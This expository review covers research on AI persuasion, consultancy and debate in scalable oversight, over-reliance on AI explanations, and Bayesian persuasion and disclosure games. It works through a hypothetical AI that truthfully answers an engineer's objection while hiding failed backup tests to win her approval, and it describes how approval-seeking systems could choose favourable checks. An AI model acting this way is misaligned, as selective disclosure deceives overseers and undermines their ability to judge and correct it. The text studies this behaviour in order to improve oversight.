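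| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours using a tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did not improve by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

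Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Normally the AI answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

*Just the Facts* found that a concise AI was as persuasive as a wordy one, which doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. The concise AI still made about two-thirds as many factual claims as the standard version, whereas the slowed AI made only about a third as many. The concise AI also argued about conspiracy theories, where a few good facts may be enough.

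Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case, more claims may make the listener more likely to hear the argument that matters most to them, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the second case, the AI would reach a crux without looking for it. The third fits the working definition of manipulating, because an AI can produce a long list of arguments whether or not its conclusion is true. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

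They do show how badly people judged what they were reading. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. So an overseer's feeling of being well informed after a conversation is not evidence that they are.

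Speed makes checking harder. A typical conversation in these experiments lasts 14 minutes, so a person who meets 37 claims in that time has about 23 seconds for each, without allowing any time to reply. Limiting the number of claims in an approval request might help the engineer, but it would also give the system more reason to choose its facts carefully.

In a fourth experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence on average compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The sums were tiny, but this is some evidence that the AI can influence what people do as well as how they answer on a rating scale.

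Most of the change in attitudes later disappeared. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading limits how much one conversation can change public opinion, but it offers little protection when people decide immediately. If the engineer's doubts return after the hospital has moved its records, they come too late to affect the decision.

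### Listeners with expertise or firm views

The experts in this study were persuaders and the listeners were members of the public, so the results don't show how well an AI can persuade a specialist about her own subject.

The nearest evidence compares participants by how much they knew about an issue before they discussed it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th, so knowledge reduced the AI's advantage, but not by much. However, someone at the 75th percentile of an online sample may still know far less about a policy than a civil servant who works on it.

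An expert's knowledge may also fail to cover the claims that matter. The engineer knows how databases work, so she would notice if the system described them incorrectly, but not if it made a false claim about what happened on this server last March. The more a proposal depends on information only the AI has examined, the less her training protects her.

Firm views don't reliably protect people either. In the 2025 study, conversations moved people who initially disagreed with the AI by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for everyone, probably in part because they had more room to move. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. This switch from opposition to support is what matters when an overseer must approve or refuse.

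Someone can oppose a policy in a survey without being deeply committed to that position. In the 2024 experiments, beliefs changed less among people whose conspiracy theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. The bunking experiments included only people who were unsure about a theory, so they don't show whether an AI could talk a firm disbeliever into one.

Those experiments do suggest that existing views can make people more resistant to accurate arguments than to false ones. In the first three, the more inclined participants were to believe in conspiracies generally, the less the AI moved them when it argued against a conspiracy theory, relative to when it argued for one. An overseer who has approved a system's last fifty proposals without trouble could have the opposite bias to the wary engineer. She might closely examine a warning about the fifty-first but accept a reassuring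 summary almost without question.

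## Experiments that measure whether the listener judges better

Nearly all the experiments so far have measured how much people moved toward the AI's position. To find out whether an AI helps people judge better, researchers have to ask questions with known answers, score people's responses for accuracy, and use an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong.

Most experiments that measure whether the listener judges better come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. They usually compare two formats, consultancy and debate.

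### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one AI adviser argues to a judge for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran it as follows:

1. The judge gets a question about a science-fiction story, with one right and one wrong answer, but can't read the story.
2. The consultant, a language model that can read the story, gets one of the two answers to defend. Half of the time it is the wrong one.
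3. The consultant makes its case in up to 300 words, and the judge asks questions. This continues for three rounds.
4. The judge chooses an answer.

In debate, two copies of the same model each defend one of the answers. They write up to 150 words per round, so the judge has no more to read than in consultancy. Both write at the same time and respond to each other in the next round. Each debater has a reason to expose whatever the other has invented or left out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

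In both formats, a program marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, so the judge could trust at least those words.

Because the consultant is wrong half the time, persuasion alone can't raise the judge's score. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers that consultants defend and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

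If a consultant's charm made judges 20 percentage points more likely to believe it both when it was right and when it was wrong, the judges' accuracy would not change. A judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time, the same as by guessing.

Human judges got 60% of the questions right without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. The consultant, a single adviser trying to win, still raised their accuracy by 18 percentage points. The verified quotations may explain some of this gain, and so may the choice of judges, since the researchers trained 30 people and kept the best 21.

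Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by having the model write up to 16 versions of each argument and another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, this made verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate when the judge heard from a single consultant, because the extra skill helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. That is a bad sign for an overseer who hears from only one system, although the researchers didn't repeat this test with human judges.

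### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer often has a view before the AI says anything, unlike a judge asked about a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who already had views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs and half held sceptical ones. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

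Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then answered again. The consultants and debaters had reference sources to cite. There were 448 consultant sessions and 448 debate sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy before consultancy | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
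| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

The sessions closest to belief-targeted dialogue are those in which the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. Judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one in 62 of 83 sessions (75%) when the consultant was right, and gave up the right answer in 71 of 140 sessions (51%) when the consultant was wrong.

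The judges gave in more often when the consultant was right, which wouldn't happen if only fluency mattered. They still ended up less accurate than they began, because they had started out right more often than wrong and so had more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. Listening can therefore make people less accurate even when they are fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

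Judges with mainstream beliefs were worse at telling right consultants from wrong ones. A right consultant changed their answer in 78% of these sessions and a wrong one in 61%, compared with 72% and 39% for sceptics. It isn't clear why. Sceptics may have been warier of a confident adviser, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups after consultancy was not significant in the researchers' statistical model.

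Judges' confidence was also less accurate after consultancy, where they heard from one adviser, than after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect score is 0, and always saying "50%" gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said "50%".

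The consultants learned about a judge's doubts only from the questions the judge asked, and nobody checked whether they had addressed a reason that was decisive for the judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence about one-sided argument, but weaker evidence about arguments that target a decisive reason. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

### Newer results with human judges

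*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger and more recent experiment. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than GPT-4o. Each participant judged only one exchange.

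Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The first result overstates the benefit of debate because that group started below 50%, so guessing at random would have produced almost 9 of the 16 points it gained. Comparing the two groups' final scores is safer and gives debate an advantage of about 9 points. More than two in five judges still chose the false statement after a debate.

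An organisation could get more accurate judgments by asking several people. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate first brought no further improvement. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments, but only about a quarter were that confident.

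Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models to save people's time would not be safe, because debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, which had no assigned prior belief in this test, fell from 84% to 77% after a consultancy.

Debate has weaknesses with human judges too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which the way one side presented its case could shift verdicts toward it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

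One objection is that consultancy is an unfair comparison for single advisers, because it makes the consultant defend a false answer half the time, which no company would order its assistant to do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) addresses this objection by using a version of consultancy without forced false advocacy. Real systems do argue for false answers less often than consultants in the standard setup. But the objection matters less for the cases where they do, because the overseer then faces the same task as a judge with a wrong consultant.

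### Explanations and over-reliance

Consultants try to win, whereas an AI that only gives its advice and reasons might be easier to judge. Designers of decision aids long hoped it would be. For example, a doctor who could see why a program suspected pneumonia should be able to notice when the reason made no sense. The danger is over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or handing the system decisions it shouldn't make.

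Many early studies seemed to show that explanations improve judgment, because people who received them made better decisions than people without any AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that made people defer more to the AI would have raised their score, and the conspiracy experiments have the same weakness.

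Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the test questions it was a written argument for an answer.

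People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with just showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In the pilot study, the loss of accuracy was smaller when the AI also highlighted words that counted against its answer.

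Written explanations from newer AI systems don't seem to have solved the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the paper, these results shouldn't be read as better discernment, because the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

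*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did.

Their own experiment, with 304 people, varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also shifted beliefs, but made fewer people switch sides. An honest adviser with good but incomplete evidence would also write in a detailed, moderately confident way, so its tone wouldn't distinguish it from an adviser that was only trying to persuade.

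Giving people something to check seems more promising than giving them a better argument. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. The paper also cites studies in which designs that made people stop and think reduced over-reliance, though people liked those designs less.

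Too little trust is also a problem. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes users who hesitated to accept an AI's predictions even though it was much more accurate than they were, and explanations didn't stop them hesitating. An engineer who hesitated like this would block safe database moves, and her organisation would eventually look for a way around her.

### Judging alone afterwards

Researchers can test whether listeners have learned anything by taking the AI away and giving them new questions. Buçinca and colleagues did this in the exercise experiment described in the first section, and people improved. This test is stricter than measuring accuracy during the conversation, when someone can score well by copying a correct answer.

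Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tried this with a chatbot modelled on the one from the 2024 conspiracy experiments. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people looked at news headlines with pictures and decided whether each was real or fabricated. Each session had three stages:

1. They judged four items alone.
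2. They discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged the items again.
3. They judged new items alone.

Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 points during the conversations. People who had been wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and people who had been right kept theirs in 99%.

Those figures are weak evidence of how well people evaluated the AI's arguments. The researchers had removed in advance the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so a participant who agreed with everything it wrote would have done very well.

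People's accuracy on the new items that followed fell over the weeks and was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline was in fabricated items, while people recognised real news about as well as before.

The study can't establish that the chatbot damaged people's judgment, because it had no group that did the same tasks without an AI. Boredom or harder items in later sessions could explain the fall. People also did much better at the start of each session, before talking to the AI, than such damage would predict. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI may have contributed to the fall.

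The lack of improvement is better supported. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy at the start of sessions runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Unless later items were harder, three rounds of practice with the chatbot therefore taught people little or nothing they could use without it. Yet about a quarter of participants went from doubting that the AI was teaching them anything to believing that it was.

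The chatbot's style may have affected accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be slightly less accurate on fabricated items at the time (a correlation of −0.18) but more accurate afterwards (0.29). This is only weak evidence, because the researchers looked at many tactics and didn't assign any of them at random. It fits the idea that people learn more when they have to do some of the thinking themselves.

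This difference matters most to an overseer when she reviews one proposal after another. If the system explains why the old database can stay online during a migration, and she understands the explanation, she should be able to spot a later plan in which the database can't stay online. If she has only learned that the system tends to be right, she'll approve both plans.

### Supplying counterarguments or having people build them

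*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared having people argue the other side themselves with having an AI supply the opposing arguments. The 527 US participants discussed political questions, such as whether every voter should be able to vote by mail, in two sessions two weeks apart.

Some participants defended their own view while the AI argued against it. Others had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it. The AI acted either as an opponent in a debate or as a partner in a friendlier discussion. A comparison group of 58 people wrote essays without an AI.

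The AI that supplied the counterarguments had the larger immediate effect. It moved people further toward the other side's position, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and did more to narrow the gap between their ratings of the two sides.

People who had to build the opposing case became slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives in general (0.17 standard deviations) during the two weeks after the first session. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and neither approach produced a significant change over the whole study, so the finding needs to be replicated.

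People who built the opposing case by writing an essay alone reported understanding the other side about half a standard deviation better at the time than people who did the task with an AI. An AI that keeps restating someone's real opinion may distract them from taking the other side seriously. The friendlier discussion did less harm than the debate.

None of these outcomes measures accuracy. Someone who argues for a view can convince herself of it whether or not it is true, so asking the engineer to write the best argument for an unsafe database move could make her more likely to approve it. Asking her to write the best argument against a move she is inclined to approve seems safer, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether either exercise improves decisions.

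### From paid volunteers to overseers

None of the experiments described here tested an AI that explains its own conduct to a person who can stop it. Consultancy comes closest. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. But the engineer's situation differs from that of a paid volunteer with a question about masks, and some of the differences should help her.

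Khan and colleagues' trained judges were right 78% of the time after a consultancy, while Rahman and colleagues' untrained judges were right only 60% of the time. This comparison overstates the effect of training, because the trained judges also had verified quotations to rely on and no opinions to defend, and the two groups answered different questions.

She is also accountable for the result. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people accept less wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile, and someone who will have to explain to a hospital why a move failed has a better reason to check than someone earning a few dollars. Accountability can also discourage checking. If her managers complain about every delay but rarely trace a fault back to the person who approved the change, approving is the safest choice for her career.

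Real systems are also right more often than the consultants, which makes the overseer's job harder. Across all of Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If an overseer responded the same way to a system with 95 good proposals and 5 bad ones, she would refuse about 15 of the good ones and approve about 3 of the bad ones. She would make about 18 mistakes, compared with 5 if she approved everything, so a simple count of errors would make her review look harmful even though it stopped two bad proposals. A real overseer would probably learn to trust such a system and refuse less often, which would let through more good proposals and more bad ones.

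An engineer with access to the logs can look for what the system left out. This is her largest advantage over the volunteers in most of these experiments, who had only the conversation to go on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in an earlier study by Michael and colleagues, human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies a situation much closer to hers. Trained participants each reviewed 12 court cases, with ten minutes per case, and decided whether each legal requirement was satisfied. They could always open the case files, and in half of the reviews they also had an AI's recommendations and citations. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. An approval system with a similar rule would reward an AI for giving its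 overseer too much to read.

But that AI was assessing other people's paperwork and had nothing of its own to defend. The consultants at least had a side to argue, which is a crude substitute for having a stake in the outcome. However, researchers assigned them that side, whereas a system explaining its own conduct also chose the conduct. If training had rewarded that system for getting its proposals approved, its bad proposals would tend to be ones it could defend convincingly, rather than a random sample of falsehoods.

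Adding a second AI to argue against the proposal would turn the consultancy into a debate, and the results with human judges suggest this would help. The critic would need the same access to the logs as the system it criticises. A copy of the same model might share its mistakes, or whatever leads it to seek approval. The benefit may also shrink as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Engels and colleagues in which every oversight method they tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

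Checking quotations is less reliable when the AI is explaining its own actions. Khan and colleagues' judges could trust a verified quotation because the consultant couldn't change the story. If the database system writes the logs that the engineer reads, a quotation can match the log and still misstate what the system did.

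## How true statements, chosen for the listener, can mislead

Even if the logs are accurate and every quotation from them is genuine, the engineer can still reach the wrong decision, because the system chooses what to quote. In the bunking experiments, mostly accurate claims misled people who couldn't tell how the model had picked them. Economists have worked out how far selected evidence can move a perfectly rational listener who knows how the speaker chose it.

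### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a speaker who controls what evidence a rational listener will see. In the main example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without evidence she acquits everyone.

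The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. He must by law report the full outcome, and the judge knows which investigation he chose. A perfect investigation would get him convictions in 30% of cases, but he can raise that to 60% by choosing a less accurate one.

His best option is a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also points to guilt for three out of seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees a positive result, the probability of guilt is therefore

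$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

This is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible.

The prosecutor hasn't lied or hidden anything, and the judge has reasoned correctly. After the test, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 for 60% of defendants and at 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.3, the figure she started with. Probability theory fixes this average, but not how her beliefs are spread around it. The prosecutor chooses a test that raises her belief only just to the threshold in each case she convicts, because making her more certain wouldn't change the verdict.

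The investigation raises the conviction rate from 0% to 60% but doesn't make the judge any more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is also 70.

A speaker has the same opportunity when an overseer must decide whether to approve a plan. If she is already inclined to refuse, bad news leaves the speaker no worse off, while good news may win her approval. A system that developers had rewarded for approvals could learn to run checks that every sound plan passes and many unsafe plans pass too, and then report every result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a speaker who has chosen the best test for his purposes never wants to investigate further, whatever the result. A system like this would have no reason to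 look for a problem that its checks had missed.

The model assumes that all the possible states of the world can be listed, which nobody can do in most real cases. This difficulty is discussed in *bayesian persuasion*, a post by an economist on the forum LessWrong that connects the model to the dangers of persuasive AI. The basic model also assumes that the speaker and the listener start with the same beliefs. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies the case in which they don't, which is closer to belief-targeted dialogue, where the AI starts by looking for a disagreement.

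### Answering one objection and leaving another error alone

In an invented example, the database move is acceptable only if the old database stays online throughout and the backup works. These two conditions are independent. The engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the database will stay online and a 95% chance that the backup works, so she puts the chance of both at 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. She approves a plan only if she is at least 80% sure it is acceptable, so she refuses this one.

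The AI asks why, and she replies that the database might go offline. The AI shows her proof that it won't. It also knows from test restores that the backup has only a 60% chance of working, but doesn't mention this.

| | Database stays online | Backup works | Plan is acceptable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the start | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | Refuse |
| After the AI answers her objection | 100% | 95% | 95% | Approve |
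| If the AI had also told her about the backup | 100% | 60% | 60% | Refuse |

Everything the AI told her is true, and it answered her actual objection. She also reasoned correctly from what she knew. But her estimate, which was 12.5 points below the informed figure of 60% before the conversation, is now 35 points above it. If she approved 100 moves like this one, she would expect about 5 to go ahead without a working backup, when the real number would be about 40.

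Whether the database would go offline was a crux for her, because settling it changed her decision. The backup wasn't a crux at first. Learning about it then would have lowered her estimate from 47.5% to 30%, and she would have refused either way. It became a crux only after the AI removed her doubt about the database, because the same news would then have lowered her estimate from 95% to 60% and reversed her decision. So an AI that looks only for the beliefs behind a refusal can miss the beliefs an approval would depend on.

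In an honest double crux, both parties show what their conclusions depend on, so the AI would also have had to give its own view of the backup. The engineer would have seen that they disagreed about that too, by 95% to 60%. She would still have refused the move, but for a better reason, and someone could have fixed the backup before Saturday.

The short explanations that planning researchers studied at least supported a plan that was best in the robot's own model. In this case, though, according to the AI's own figures, the engineer should refuse.

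An honest AI still can't tell her everything in ten minutes, and it doesn't have to. If it thought the backup had a 90% chance of working, correcting her estimate wouldn't change her decision. But small disagreements can add up, so it isn't enough for the AI to mention only those that would change the decision by themselves. Suppose a plan had ten independent conditions, and the engineer put each at 99% while the AI put each at 97%. Her overall figure would be 90% and the AI's would be 74%. If the AI corrected any one of her estimates, she would still be at 89% and would approve. The AI could avoid this problem by answering her objection and also giving its own estimate for the whole plan.

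### What a listener can infer from silence

A listener who knows that the AI is seeking her approval might guess why it didn't mention the backup. Economists call such situations disclosure games, in which the speaker can't lie but may withhold information, and the listener takes that into account.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague, but he can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. Being vague therefore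 never gets him a better price than giving the exact number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyses a salesman who can conceal data about his product but can't misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, her best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything he leaves out is very unfavourable. He responds by disclosing everything.

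If the engineer followed this policy, she would notice that the AI had shown her no restore tests, assume they had gone badly, and refuse until she saw them. A system with good results would show them immediately, so only one with bad results would withhold them. The policy would protect her even if no rule required the AI to mention the backup.

However, this protection requires the overseer to know what the AI could have disclosed, and she may not. The apple buyers know there is a number to ask about, but the engineer is 95% sure of the backup and may not be thinking about it. When the buyer in Milgrom's game can't detect withholding, the salesman can report the data that favour his product and leave out the rest. An AI that has read years of logs will know about many possible problems its overseer has never considered, and she can't draw conclusions from its silence about those.

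She also has to know that the AI has the information. Suppose she does think of the backup, but believes there is only a 50% chance that the AI has tested it. To keep things simple, suppose a test would settle whether the backup works, and that the AI stays silent if it hasn't run the test or if the backup failed. Then

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05} \approx 0.90$$

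The AI's silence lowers her confidence in the backup from 95% to 90%, because the AI may have nothing to report. Once the AI has proved that the database will stay online, she approves the move. Its silence would lead her to refuse only if she were more than about 79% sure that it had tested the backup. Keeping her unsure about what it had checked would therefore help a system get her approval.

Disclosure must also be easy. Grossman points out that a doctor can quickly tell a patient which medical school he attended, but that explaining his contribution to the study of ulcers might take four years of medical training. A patient can't infer much if he doesn't try. An AI has the best reason to look for a person's crux when a full explanation would take too long, which is also when silence is least informative. If the engineer treated every omission as a bad sign, she would refuse sound plans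 because the system couldn't cover every possible problem in ten minutes.

Finally, someone has to be able to check the statements. Grossman's seller can't get away with lying about the number of apples because buyers can count them. The doctor could say he was the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that claim is too vague to check. If the database system writes its own logs, the engineer may have no independent way to check them.

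Even when all these conditions hold, scepticism about missing results doesn't solve the problem in the courtroom example. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a version in which the prosecutor may hide his results, but the judge knows which test he ran and can verify what he reports. She can see through any concealment, but she still convicts 60% of defendants, as before, because the prosecutor gained his advantage when he chose the test. An overseer in her position would also need some say in which checks the system runs. Medical journals and regulators follow a similar principle when they require researchers to register a clinical trial's design before it begins.

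Selection can sway such a careful listener only up to a limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication would serve the speaker better than the one in their model. An engineer who started at 47.5%, shared the AI's starting beliefs and knew how it chose its evidence would approve at most 0.475 / 0.8, or about 59%, of such plans. The limit doesn't apply to an engineer who takes the AI's messages at face value.

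### Why honest advisers also start from the listener's beliefs

An honest adviser may also need to know an overseer's reasons, so these results don't show that she should distrust every system that asks for them. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) argue in *Change My View* that rational people sometimes need to share background assumptions before evidence can bring their views closer together.

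Their opening example is the September 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Ford had accused Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, of sexual assault. In a poll before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. The same testimony left the two parties further apart. Days afterwards, only 22% of Americans were unsure, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

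Rational people can disagree about the same evidence. In the model that Freeborn and colleagues use, evidence affects a conclusion only through a background belief, such as whether the source is reliable. Two people who see the same evidence will therefore disagree about the conclusion if they disagree about the background belief. The size of their disagreement is calculated in the same way as the change in Anna's opposition to nuclear power.

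Suppose two engineers read a monitoring tool's report that a database move is safe. After reading it, the first is 90% sure that the tool is reliable and the second is only 20% sure. They agree that the move is 95% likely to be safe if the tool is reliable and 45% likely if it isn't, so the first is 90% confident that the move is safe and the second is 55% confident. A longer report from the same tool might do little to close this 35-point gap, but evidence that the tool is reliable would help. An AI trying to explain the plan to the second engineer should therefore find out what she thinks of the tool before showing her more results.

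This small model doesn't fully explain what happened after the Senate hearing. In the model, the same evidence would move both people's beliefs in the same direction, but the hearing seems to have pushed people in opposite directions. Freeborn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that rational people can diverge like this when more beliefs are involved.

They also looked for the effect in 3,051 debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes it. One person argued that a high salary in an unpleasant job was better than a lower salary in an enjoyable one. An unsuccessful reply began by criticising his reasoning, while a successful one agreed that more money makes people happier up to a point, then argued that it matters less once someone is comfortable.

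Across the debates, conceding a point and showing empathy predicted success, while challenging the other person's assumptions and changing the subject predicted failure. Using logic and evidence was also weakly associated with failure. But a language model labelled the strategies with limited human checking, and the researchers hadn't yet controlled for topic or reply length. The experiments on conspiracy theories are stronger evidence because researchers randomly varied the AI's instructions. In those experiments, facts mattered much more than rapport. Concessions may still help when people disagree about what matters rather than about what happened.

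The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these correlations. It gives an honest adviser a good reason to begin with the listener's beliefs, but not to rely on beliefs that the adviser thinks are wrong. If the AI told the engineer that she was right to trust the backup, it would seem to be conceding a point, and she might accept the rest of its case more easily. But its case would then depend on a claim that it had good reason to doubt. Its silence about the backup has nearly the same effect, because the proof that the database will stay online justifies approval only if the backup works.

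### Does the silent AI manipulate the engineer?

By the working definition, it does if it would have sent the same message however bad the backup was. Philosophers have proposed several more formal accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys. According to the entry, even accurate information might be manipulative because of how someone selects it. The accounts differ on why that would be.

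One traditional idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. On this account, the AI did not manipulate the engineer, because she considered relevant evidence and drew the correct conclusion from her beliefs. This seems to be a weakness in the account. Massimo Renzo, one of the philosophers covered in the entry, argues instead that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason. His account fits the example much better, provided that the AI meant to mislead her. The AI's plan depended on her being reasonable, since a careless engineer might have ignored the proof about the database and refused the move.

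In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. The engineer is vulnerable because she is overconfident about the backup and has little time. It is harder to decide whether the influence is covert. She knows that the AI wants her approval and can see exactly how it answered her objection, but she doesn't know that it withheld the test results. If hiding that selection is enough to make the influence covert, the AI manipulated her under this definition.

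The AI could stop being covert by telling her that it had addressed only her stated objection and left out other risks, so that she could ask about them. The account is useful here because it identifies something a designer could change. But the Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that covertness can't be essential to manipulation in general, since people usually notice when someone nags them or tries to make them feel guilty.

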